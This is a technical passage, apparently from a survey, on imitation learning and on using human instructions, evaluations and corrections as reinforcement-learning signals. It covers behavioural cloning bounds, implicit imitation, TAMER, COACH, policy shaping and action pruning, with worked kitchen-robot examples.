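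The improvement comes from counting errors by whole run instead of by step. The older argument started from the error rate per step on the expert's route, then bounded the damage such errors could do once the learner was in control. Foster and colleagues look at the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. Until their first disagreement the two have visited the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R, and with the logarithmic loss the chance of such a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the run is.

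In the example above, the slip rate stayed at 0.1% when the task doubled in length. But a 200-step demonstration contains twice as many decisions to learn from as a 100-step one. If the extra data halves the slip rate, the policy loses about 10 points over 200 steps, so the loss doubles instead of quadrupling.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the learner must use the same policy at every step, as most neural networks do. If it has to fit a separate policy for each step, longer demonstrations provide no extra data about each one, and the dependence on H² returns. Second, the family must contain the expert's policy. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, the guarantee for the simplest form of cloning has an extra term of RHε, which more data can't remove. Third, the expert must act deterministically. If the expert acts partly at random,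 regret falls only with 1/√n, and in the worst case the learner again needs a number of demonstrations that grows with H². A human driver probably violates the last two conditions.

Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can beat cloning for every family of policies. They still expect interaction to help in practice, and construct cases where it does. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated pattern but the second is easy to learn. A learner that can ask questions can get the first move wrong and learn to recover, whereas one that only has recordings has to learn the complicated pattern.

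In experiments, they cloned neural networks that had learned to make a simulated figure walk and to play the Atari game BeamRider. When total reward was rescaled so that longer tasks weren't worth more, regret did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. The clones could in principle match their experts exactly because they had the same architecture, which nobody can arrange when the expert is a person.

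Like Abbeel and Ng's, these guarantees compare the learner only with the expert, so a learner that perfectly copies a poor driver has zero regret.

### Using the expert as a source of information about the world

Price and Boutilier, in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999), proposed a learner that doesn't have to copy the expert it watches. Their fullest account is *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003). The learner knows its own reward function but has to discover how its actions change the world. It can see every state that the expert, which they call a "mentor", passes through, but not the expert's actions. In a noisy world the states may not reveal the actions, since an expert who tries to go north may end up further east.

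They assume that the learner and expert have the same set of states and don't interfere with each other. They also assume at first that the learner can do whatever the expert does, although the learner doesn't know which of its own actions would have the same effect. The expert doesn't have to share the learner's goals, cooperate, or even know that the learner is watching.

First, the learner estimates how the expert moves from state to state. If it has seen the expert leave a square nine times to the east and once to the south, its estimate is 90% east and 10% south. The full method also includes a prior belief, which matters when there are few observations. The estimate, written P_E(s′ | s), gives the chance of each next state but doesn't include actions.

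The learner then adds one term to the usual calculation of a state's value:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{ \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\;\; \sum_{s'} P_E(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \Big\}$$

The first term in the braces is the best the learner can do with the actions it knows about. The second is what it would get by doing whatever the expert does. Once the learner knows its own actions perfectly, the second term is redundant, because the expert's action is one of them. But early on the second term can be far more accurate, because a novice spreads its attempts over many states and actions, while an expert repeatedly passes through the same states and usually does the same thing in each.

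Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the current state gives no reward. The best action the learner knows leads to a state worth 2, and the expert's action, which the learner doesn't know, leads to one worth 5. The first action is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the learner values the current state at 4.5. This makes the current state, and the states that lead to it, look worth exploring before the learner knows which action achieves that value.

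The estimate of 4.5 could rest on a single observation, or on none at all if the expert has never visited the state and the learner is relying on its prior belief. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each option and compares the results:

$$V_{\text{own}} - c\,\sigma_{\text{own}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{expert}} - c\,\sigma_{\text{expert}}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation that reflects how uncertain the transition probabilities are and how much value depends on them. The constant c sets how cautious the learner is. If the penalties are 0.5 and 4, the lower bounds are 1.3 and 0.5. The first is higher, so the learner rejects the expert's information. It values the state at 1.8 rather than 1.3 because it uses the lower bounds only to choose between the two estimates. If further observations cut the penalty on the expert-based estimate to 1, that estimate's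 lower bound rises to 3.5 and the learner returns to valuing the state at 4.5.

The learner also uses the expert's movements to decide where to focus its computation. Whenever the expert leaves a state, the learner recalculates that state's value, and then the values of other states that the change is likely to affect. If the expert's action looks best when the learner has to act, the learner picks whichever of its own actions seems to have the most similar effect. Early guesses may be wrong, so the learner must also sometimes try other actions at random.

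Price and Boutilier tested the method in grid worlds. The hardest was a maze of 25 by 25 squares with 286 obstacles, where the shortest route to the goal took 133 steps and 10% of moves did not go as intended. A learner without an expert took about 200,000 steps to find a reliable way to the goal. A learner that watched an expert took about 20,000. By then, the unaided learner had not yet reached the goal.

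Another experiment used a grid designed to mislead the learner. The grid was 10 by 10 squares, with a reward of 1 in the far corner and several islands worth 5 enclosed by obstacles. The islands could be reached only by moving diagonally, which no agent could do. The learner's prior belief allowed for the expert to move in any direction, and the expert never came close enough to the islands for its moves to correct that belief. Without the confidence test, the learner consistently got stuck beside the islands, as if it could move diagonally. With the test, and c set to 5, it always escaped and did only slightly worse than a learner with no expert.

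### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

The confidence test doesn't help if the expert has abilities that the learner lacks. A learner that has watched the expert cross a gap a thousand times may be rightly certain of where the expert ends up, but if it can't cross the gap itself, it will overvalue the edge and keep returning to it. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, Price and Boutilier give the example of a new elevator controller that could learn from the old one even though the elevators have been upgraded.

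Their first remedy is a feasibility test. In each state, the learner compares the expert's pattern of next states with the pattern that each of its own actions produces. If every action differs from the expert's by more than chance would explain, the learner drops the expert's term for that state. The learner starts by assuming that it can do what the expert does. This assumption tends to correct itself when it is wrong, because an inflated value draws the learner to the state, where it collects the data for the test.

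But dropping the term can remove too much guidance. Suppose the expert can move east and the learner can't, but the learner can move north-east and then south. The second remedy, k-step repair, looks for such detours. The learner checks whether it already knows a path of at most k steps that rejoins the expert's route. If so, it can safely drop the expert's term, since value will reach the state through the detour. If not, it keeps the term for now and explores nearby at random, giving up after a set number of attempts.

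One experiment tested repair by putting a river three steps wide between the start and a goal with a reward of 1. Each step in the water carried a penalty of 0.2. The expert crossed by moving east, which the learner could not do. A learner with only the feasibility test followed the expert into the river, found that it couldn't copy the crossing, and from then on avoided the water, which kept it from the goal. The learner with repair (k = 3) kept taking penalties in the river until it found a way across, then quickly settled on the best route. An unaided learner reached the goal only once in ten runs. If there had been no way across, the repair attempts would have been wasted, so the number of attempts needs a limit.

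### What a poor expert can do to the learner

Because the learner scores everything with its own reward function, a poor expert does limited harm. The value of following the expert from now on is

$$V_{E}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_E(s' \mid s)\,V_E(s')$$

where the transitions are the expert's and the reward R is the learner's. If the learner can do what the expert does, it can get at least this much, so V_E is a lower bound on the best value available to it. A bad expert only makes the bound low. Once the learner finds a better action of its own, the maximum in the value calculation ignores the expert.

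If the household robot's owner hurries because they underestimate the risk of breakages, they would mislead an IRL learner. A robot that uses implicit imitation already has the right reward function. It would notice that the owner breaks one in ten mugs, and value the owner's way of carrying them at 7. When it discovers careful carrying, which is worth 9, it will switch to that.

An expert with a different goal can also be useful. In another maze, the learner knew a long, safe route to its goal. There was also a shortcut, but squares along its sides sent the learner back to the start, so the learner rarely got through by exploring at random. The expert used the shortcut to reach a different goal. By watching the expert, the learner found the way through and nearly doubled the rate at which it reached its own goal.

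The protection is weaker in practice. In theory, the learner explores long enough to find the best policy with or without an expert. But designers usually reduce exploration sooner, to benefit from what the learner already knows, and the learner may then settle for the expert's mediocre route. Price and Boutilier trained an expert to take the upper side of every loop in a course, then gave the learner a reward that favoured the lower side. The learner needed more exploration to find its own best route reliably when the loops were longer. They argue that a mediocre solution is still better than none, and that the learner might not have found anything better alone in a task hard enough to need an expert.

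This protection requires somebody to supply the reward function in advance, because the learner must score states it has never visited to tell whether the expert's destination is worth reaching. Price and Boutilier defend this requirement by arguing that designers can often describe a good outcome even when they can't describe how the world works. That is reasonable for a maze, but less so for driving, since Abbeel and Ng found that they could drive well but couldn't write down what good driving is. A wrong reward function would also remove the protection, since the learner would use it to judge the expert. Price and Boutilier mention combining their method with IRL when the learner believes that its goals and the expert's partly overlap, but leave this for future research.

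### Learning from states without actions

The term "implicit imitation" now also has a broader meaning. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses it for any method that learns from an expert's states without seeing the actions, which is also called learning from observation. Such data are easier to collect than data that include actions. A video, for example, shows where a person's hands went but not what commands their muscles received. However, many of these methods have no reward function of their own and aim only to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

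Behavioural cloning from observation copies an expert from recorded states alone by inferring the missing actions. The learner first acts at random and trains a model to predict which action links one state to the next. It applies the model to the expert's recorded states, then trains a policy to copy the inferred actions. In an extended version, the learner also acts with this policy, uses the new experience to improve the model, and repeats the process.

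Adversarial methods avoid the guessing by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's state changes from the learner's. The more the learner's state changes look like the expert's, the higher its reward. One recent variant, DiffAIL, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to restore data that has had noise added to it. The model is trained on the expert's data, so it restores expert-like behaviour more accurately, and the learner gets a higher reward when the restoration error is small. These methods reward resemblance to the expert, so a learner that found a better way of doing the task would get a lower reward.

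A method from the same two researchers is closer to the original idea. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an expert's recorded states to a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network and learns from rewards in the ordinary way. For each of the expert's state changes, the learner looks for the most similar change in its own experience and assumes that the expert took the same action. During training, it mixes two errors, one for its own move and one for what the expert did in a similar state:

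$$L = \Phi\, L_{\text{expert}} + (1-\Phi)\, L_{\text{own}}, \qquad \Phi = \min(q \cdot w,\; e)$$

The three ingredients of Φ each lie between 0 and 1. q is high if the network currently assigns a higher value to the expert's action than to the learner's, w grows with the amount of training the network has had on similar states, and e is high if the guess about the expert's action looks reliable. With q = 0.8, w = 0.5 and e = 0.3, the expert's part of the loss gets a weight of 30%. As in the original confidence test, the expert has less influence where the evidence is poor or the learner has found a better action.

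Unlike Price and Boutilier's learner, this one doesn't need to know the reward function beforehand. But the expert's records contain no rewards, so the formula approximates the reward for the expert's move with the reward the learner received for its own move from a similar state. This approximation should matter little where most moves earn no reward, and more where neighbouring moves earn very different rewards.

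Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis found that the method achieved returns up to 130% higher than a standard deep Q-network. A version for learners with different abilities, which searches for detours much as k-step repair does, learned up to 64% faster than the methods they compared it with. Both figures are best cases, and the experts were other trained networks. Records of human experts would probably be harder to match with the learner's own experience.

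### Whether people copy or infer goals

Psychologists have run a similar comparison on people by fitting competing learning rules to their choices. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, asked participants to choose repeatedly between two symbols. In the first experiment, one symbol won a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. Between their own choices, participants saw which symbol a demonstrator chose, but not whether it won. The demonstrator was a computer that picked the better symbol either 80% of the time (skilled) or 20% (unskilled), though participants believed it was another participant.

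The researchers compared three accounts of imitation. In the first, seeing a choice briefly nudges the observer's next decision and leaves no lasting trace. In the second, the observer infers how much the other player values each symbol, as in IRL, and leans towards the player's favourite. In the third, called value shaping, the observer treats the other player's choice of a symbol d as if it had been rewarded:

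$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha\,[1 - Q(d)]$$

With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, the symbol's value rises to 0.2 after one observed choice, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. The observer doesn't need a theory about why the other player chose it.

Value shaping fitted the data best when the demonstrator was skilled, in experiments with 24 and 44 participants. A third experiment, with 302 participants and a different design, gave the same result. The brief-nudge account failed more clearly than goal inference because it could not explain why an observed choice still affected participants two decisions later. Value shaping and goal inference could both explain this, and value shaping came somewhat closer to the data.

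Participants copied selectively. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model without imitation fitted participants' behaviour best. Najar and colleagues suggest that people imitate more when a demonstrator's choices agree with what they have learned for themselves. People would need some experience of their own before they could apply this rule, and it could lead someone with mistaken beliefs to dismiss a good demonstrator.

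An earlier study, *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), reached the opposite conclusion about goal inference. Participants watched other people choose between slot machines that paid out different foods. The participants couldn't see which food came out, so they had to infer what the machines offered from the other people's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning explained the participants' behaviour better than simple imitation.

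Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In Collette and colleagues' task, participants watched some people who shared their tastes in food and others who didn't. Copying someone with different tastes gets you food you don't want, but if you know their tastes, you can still infer from their choices what is in the machines. In Najar and colleagues' task, everyone wanted points and a good symbol was good for everyone, so an observer gained little by working out the other player's values instead of just reinforcing what that player chose. Participants also had to repeat the demonstrator's choice before they could go on, which may have encouraged copying. Running both tasks on the same people could show whether they switch from copying to inference when the demonstrator's preferences stop matching their own.

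## Turning instructions and evaluations into training signals

A person can teach a task without doing it. Someone who can't lift a mug can still tell a robot how to carry one, or say afterwards whether it did well. Najar and Chetouani use the word "advice" for any signal a teacher communicates without performing the task. Advice is easier to give than a demonstration but harder to use, since the learner can't tell from a word like "good" what to change. The designer has to decide how the learner should interpret it, and any decision assumes something about what the person meant.

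### Kinds of advice

Najar and Chetouani first distinguish general advice, which a person can give before training starts as constraints, if-then rules or a plan of steps, from contextual advice, which makes sense only in the situation where the person gives it. Contextual advice can concern what the learner is about to do (an instruction) or what it has just done (feedback). Feedback can either judge an action or correct it.

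| Kind of advice | Example in the kitchen | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | "If the cup is full, carry it carefully" | Whether the cup is full |
| Contextual instruction | "Carefully", before the robot picks up a mug | Where else the instruction applies |
| Evaluative feedback | "Bad", after the robot has hurried | Which action the person meant, and what would have been better |
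| Corrective feedback | "You should have gone carefully" | Where else the correction applies |

A teacher who gives a general rule decides which features of a situation matter, but must also foresee the situations and know what the robot can sense. Contextual instructions are easier to formulate, though the learner has to guess which other situations they apply to. Evaluations, which include rankings of two recorded attempts, are the easiest to give and to build into a system. However, the learner must keep trying actions until it happens to find one the person likes.

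People don't keep to these categories. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people who could only evaluate the learner also used their evaluations to suggest future actions. The learner treated these suggestions as evaluations of past actions, and it performed much better once people had a separate channel for guidance. Some people also praise a learner just to encourage it. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, describe how giving them a button for encouragement makes their evaluations more accurate.

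### Four places where advice can enter

A typical reinforcement learner uses rewards to estimate values, the value estimates to form a policy, and the policy to choose actions. Advice can enter at any of these stages. Suppose the robot correctly values quick carrying at 7 but values careful carrying at only 6, because it hasn't yet learned that careful carrying is worth 9. Its owner has praised careful carrying, and the designer has coded the praise as a score H of +2.

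- Reward shaping adds the score to the task's own reward: R′ = R + kH, where k sets how much the person's opinion counts. Praise becomes something to collect, and its value spreads to the earlier states that lead to it.
- Value shaping adds the score to the Q-value: Q′ = Q + kH. With k = 1, careful carrying rises to 8 and overtakes quick carrying.
- Policy shaping changes how likely the learner is to choose each action. One version picks the action with the highest Q + kH but leaves the Q-values alone, so the robot's experience and its owner's opinion stay separate.
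- Decision biasing changes only the next action. The owner says "carefully", the robot obeys this once, and it learns from what happens to the mug.

With decision biasing, as with implicit imitation, bad guidance does limited harm as long as the learner has the right reward function to judge the results. The other three methods can also work for a learner whose only reward comes from the person.

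Reward shaping can teach the learner to go round in circles. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a mug to the dishwasher, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its owner says "good", worth 3, after each careful step towards the dishwasher, and says nothing when it steps back. Delivering the mug takes two steps and is worth 3 + 0.9 × (3 + 10) = 14.7. Stepping forward and back forever earns 3 on every second step, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.8, so the robot does better by never delivering the mug. If the owner answered every backward step with −3, the loop would be worth only 1.6.

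A shaping reward is safe if it has the potential-based form, in which leaving a state takes away the reward gained by entering it. People have no reason to give praise in this pattern. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues found that the learner could get stuck in loops even when the teacher was a computer program. In the game Frogger, they had to keep the reward for a "right" label at 1 because anything larger could trap the learner. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost chased it away.

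Human habits make this worse. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work by Isbell and others, who found that people give more praise than criticism and stop praising once the learner seems to have understood. A learner that maximises praise would treat the silence as a loss of reward, and might give up the behaviour the person was satisfied with. Inconsistent feedback also harms learning. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system by Pilarski and others that used a trainer's verdicts of +0.5 and −0.5 as its reward. It learned useful policies when the verdicts were consistent, and worse ones as they became less so.

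### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will approve of

One way to avoid loops is to stop adding up approval over time. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed a learner that predicts how the trainer would score each available action, then takes the one with the highest prediction. It fits the prediction Ĥ to the scores received so far:

$$\hat{H} = \arg\min_{\hat{H}} \sum_t \big[\hat{H}(s_t,a_t) - H(s_t,a_t)\big]^2, \qquad a_{t+1} = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s_{t+1},a)$$

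In the kitchen example, the prediction would be 3 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the robot would go forward every time. The robot ignores later praise because the method assumes the trainer has already considered the consequences. Zhang and colleagues interpret the score as roughly the Q-value of the action under the policy the trainer has in mind.

The learner also has to work out which action a score refers to. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds makes around 18 decisions in that 0.6-second window. For fast tasks, TAMER divides each score among the recent actions.

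Knox and Stone tested the method with human trainers in the game Tetris. By their third game, the learners cleared an average of more than 50 lines, reaching that level about ten times as fast as the best self-taught programs of the time. The comparison doesn't show which approach plays better in the end. The training was short. In a follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) told participants to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training.

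*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to learners that see an Atari bowling game as raw pixels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trained programs played better than their trainers.

Knox and Stone later tried eight ways of combining the predicted score with an ordinary task reward. Najar and Chetouani report that the methods did better the more directly the score affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the updates to the Q-values. Their explanation is that, because of discounting, a Q-value also reflects how close the learner is to its goal, while a "good" concerns only the last action. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), which deals with spoken instructions, likewise concludes from earlier work that critique is more useful as information about the policy than as reward.

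### COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same score whenever the learner takes it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They rated every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

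The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, the dog was either bad (it walked straight over the green squares), alright (it took a needlessly long detour) or good. In the third round, every dog took the long detour. On average, workers rated the first step of that detour positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

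MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner would do on average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the robot can also push the mug along the floor, which is worth 2. If it nearly always pushes, quick carrying has an advantage of 7 − 2 = 5, so the owner should praise it. Once the robot nearly always carries quickly, that advantage falls to 0 and the owner can stop commenting. When the robot mostly carries carefully, which is worth 9, quick carrying has an advantage of −2 and the owner should criticise it. A trainer can therefore lead the learner through a series of improvements, and the learner is no longer misled when praise gradually stops.

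Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), applies the feedback f directly to the parameters θ of the policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. Real trainers can't see the policy and have to estimate it from the learner's behaviour. The dog experiment also fits the theory imperfectly. A dog that has always taken the detour does nothing new by taking it again, so the advantage is zero, but the workers gave it feedback of −18.3. They may have been comparing it with the shortest route as well as with its past behaviour.

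The researchers then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, giving feedback of +1, +4 or −1 through a game controller. The robot learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave +4. This signal credited much earlier actions than the others did. With the researchers' settings, the credit for past actions halved about every four minutes going back in time for +4, and about every half second for the other signals. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

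TAMER learned three of the behaviours but failed at the two that combined simpler skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. Suppose many quick rewards have taught it to predict a score of 5 for staying still near the ball, and it predicts 3.5 for moving forward when it sees the cylinder. When both are in view, it stays still, and the trainer approves with a single +1. If the learner averages the new score with the old, its prediction for staying falls to 3, so it drives off. The researchers could reliably make the robot stop doing something by rewarding it. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

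The robot's trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew which strategies COACH could exploit, so the robot study shows what a skilled trainer can do with it. The Mechanical Turk workers showed how ordinary people give feedback, but they didn't train a COACH learner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later adapted COACH to raw images. The theory requires the learner to pick actions at random according to its policy, but trainers find such behaviour hard to judge, so this version always takes the most probable action.

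None of these interpretations suits every trainer. Zhang and colleagues cite tests with artificial feedback in which learning depended critically on whether the feedback matched the type the algorithm assumed. They also cite Loftin and others, who found that some people mainly reward correct actions, some mainly punish mistakes, and some hardly respond at all. Experience in training pets affects which strategy people use.

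### Policy shaping: labels with a known error rate

Griffith and colleagues avoid scores altogether. Their method, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" as labels that tell the learner whether an action was the best one, and it assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{action is good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

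With Δ = 3 and C = 0.8, this is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985.

| Assumed C | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.9998 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.999999 |

The same three labels can count strongly for or against the action, depending on C, which is how often the teacher is right. A teacher who is right only 30% of the time is still informative if the learner knows this and believes the opposite of each label. So even a method that stores only labels contains a model of the human, consisting of the single number C.

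The learner multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose experience favours quick carrying by 70% to 30%, and the owner's labels for careful carrying have Δ = 3, with C = 0.8 and no labels for quick carrying. The formula gives careful carrying 0.985 and quick carrying 0.5, so the combined probability of careful carrying is 0.295/(0.295 + 0.35), or 46%. Griffith and colleagues use a stricter version that assumes each state has only one best action, so every label in favour of careful carrying also counts against quick carrying:

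$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta(a)}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{b \ne a}\Delta(b)}$$

The combined probability of careful carrying is then 96%.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping and two other methods in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. With a simulated teacher who labelled every action correctly, Advise learned fastest in both games. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise did best in Frogger but worse than two of the other three methods in Pac-Man. When labels were rare or barely better than chance, it did about as well as a learner with no teacher, or better, while the other methods sometimes did much worse than that learner.

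They also gave the learner wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8, a learner that assumed 0.55 gained almost nothing from the labels. One that assumed 1.0 learned even faster than with the true value, but at C = 1 a single "right" label makes the learner certain that the action is right. The researchers warn that such overconfidence can produce a bad policy, especially when labels are rare.

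Cederborg and colleagues repeated the test with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. The learner assumed C = 0.7 and used the simpler formula, which allows several good actions. The researchers measured the average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
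| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher, which knew one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong. The unaided learner also mastered both boards eventually, so the labels sped up learning but didn't improve final performance.

On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the actions. The learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even when the experimenters had told volunteers it would count as disapproval. This may not reveal much about silence, because the actions in the videos were better than random ones, and a learner that counted every action as good also did better than one that counted every action as bad.

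The formula treats labelling errors as independent, so they should cancel out over time. But Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. An owner who wrongly believes that hurrying is safe might label quick carrying "right" ten times in a row. With C = 0.8, the learner would then calculate about a one-in-a-million chance that the owner is wrong.

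### Pruning actions

A person can also block bad actions. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the learner tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move. The learner stays where it is but receives a reward of −200 or less, as if it had fallen in, so it becomes less likely to try again. It gets no signal that a person intervened. The program stores the blocked move and can block it automatically next time, so in a small world the human can leave once the learner has tried every disastrous move.

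The human needs some idea of which actions are bad. Suppose the human's estimate of every Q-value, Q_H, is within ε of the true value Q\*. Abel and colleagues prune an action if its estimate is more than 2ε below the highest estimate in that state. Let a\* be the best action and b the one the human rates highest. Then

$$Q_H(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \ge Q^*(s,b) - \varepsilon \ge Q_H(s,b) - 2\varepsilon$$

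so the rule never removes the best action. Any action a that remains satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q_H(s,a) - \varepsilon \ge Q_H(s,b) - 3\varepsilon \ge Q_H(s,a^*) - 3\varepsilon \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 4\varepsilon$$

so it is at most 4ε worse than the best. In the kitchen, quick carrying is worth 2 less than careful carrying. An adviser with ε = 0.4 is certain to prune it, because 4ε is only 1.6. With ε = 1, it may survive.

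Abel and colleagues state the guarantee for the learner's whole policy, but the proof covers one action followed by perfect play. A learner that makes such a mistake at every step can lose up to

$$4\varepsilon + \gamma\, 4\varepsilon + \gamma^2\, 4\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{4\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

over a run. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 40ε. The best policy is still available, so the learner can avoid this loss once it has learned enough.

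The guarantee also depends on the human knowing how wrong they might be. An owner who thinks hurrying never breaks anything would value quick carrying at 10 instead of 7. If the owner correctly values careful carrying at 9 and claims to be accurate to within 0.4, the rule removes everything below 9.2, including careful carrying. The robot could never discover the mistake, because it could no longer try the better action. If the owner instead gave the correct ε of 3, the rule would keep both ways of carrying the mug and remove only pushing it along the floor.

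In a test on a simple game of catch, Abel and colleagues added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast, then had a program block such moves. Over 400,000 actions, a learner without this protection had a total return about five times worse than the protected learner's, although its performance had nearly caught up by the end. For worlds too large to list every bad move, they suggest training a classifier on the human's decisions. The classifier would have to recognise every disaster, including those in situations the learner reaches only after its behaviour has changed.

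### Instructions whose meaning the learner must discover

So far, a designer has decided in advance what each signal means. This takes programming skill and stops people from using their own words and gestures. Najar and Chetouani describe three ways a learner can work out the meanings itself. It can train on instructions that people have already translated into commands. It can match instructions to examples of someone carrying them out. Or it can try out interpretations and keep those that lead to reward, as one system did to follow written instructions for using software.

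A robot can learn its task and its teacher's vocabulary at the same time. Grizou and others (2013) built one that starts with a list of possible tasks and looks for the combination of task and word meanings that best fits what it has heard. Suppose the kitchen robot must take a mug either to the dishwasher or to a shelf on the opposite wall, and its owner uses one unfamiliar word for approval and another for disapproval. The robot moves towards the dishwasher and hears "hup". Either the dishwasher is the goal and "hup" means good, or the shelf is the goal and "hup" means bad. Moving back and forth between the two can't show which is right. But if the robot backs away from both and hears "mot", "mot" must mean bad, so "hup" means good and the mug belongs in the dishwasher.

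Najar compared several ways to learn the meaning of an instruction i from the situations in which it occurs. One averages the learner's own policy over those situations:

$$\pi(a \mid i) = \sum_s \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s \mid i)$$

If the owner raises a hand equally often in two situations, and the learner's policy gives stopping a probability of 90% in one and 60% in the other, the learner interprets the raised hand as "stop" with a probability of 75%. Another method slightly adjusts the meaning of an instruction whenever the learner changes its policy. Najar found that this method best balanced performance and computing time. Such a learner can use what it has learned about the task to interpret its teacher's instructions, then use those instructions to learn the rest of the task faster.

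An owner who always says "left" for right causes no trouble, because the learner picks up the meaning from how the owner uses the word. Inconsistent use is more serious. Najar and Chetouani observe that a system that only learns to interpret instructions can't recognise a wrong one, because the instructions are its standard of correctness. Researchers haven't systematically tested how well such systems cope with inconsistent teachers.

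### Written advice and inexact corrections

Language can carry more than a verdict, and a learner may be able to apply it to new situations. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used 1,935 examples in which Mechanical Turk workers had explained in writing why a player should make a particular move in Frogger. One neural network learned to write similar advice for any picture of the game. A second turned the picture and the advice into a score for each action, A_adv. The learner mixed these with scores from its own experience, A_exp:

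$$\pi = \text{softmax}\big(\alpha A_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha) A_{\text{exp}}\big)$$

The weight α started high and fell in steps, so for the last 4,500 of 10,500 games the learner relied on experience alone. The advised learner quickly found a decent policy, while a learner without advice struggled to reach the goal for the first 3,000 games. Advice also helped when the only rewards were +400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying, a setting in which the unaided learner ended up standing still.

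No one was watching this learner to correct the advice network when it wrote something misleading. The researchers also removed common words from the explanations before training. Standard lists of such words often include "do" and "not". If the researchers' list did, "do not move up" and "move up" would have been identical in the training data.

Corrections have a different weakness, because people are usually surer of the direction of a change than of its amount. An owner who says "slower" probably has no exact speed in mind. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) therefore treats a correction as indicating a set of acceptable actions. The method samples actions from the learner's current policy, scores each by how well it fits the set, and combines the scores with the current probabilities into a target for the policy. Suppose the robot's current policy chooses speeds of 4, 6, 9 and 12 cm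 per second with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and "slower" means anything below 8. If speeds inside the set score 0.9, the others score 0.1, and the learner multiplies the scores by the current probabilities and normalizes the results, the two slow speeds get a combined 79% instead of 30%. A speed of 6 remains twice as likely as 4. If the learner had taken the correction as an exact speed, it would have copied any error the owner made in choosing the number.

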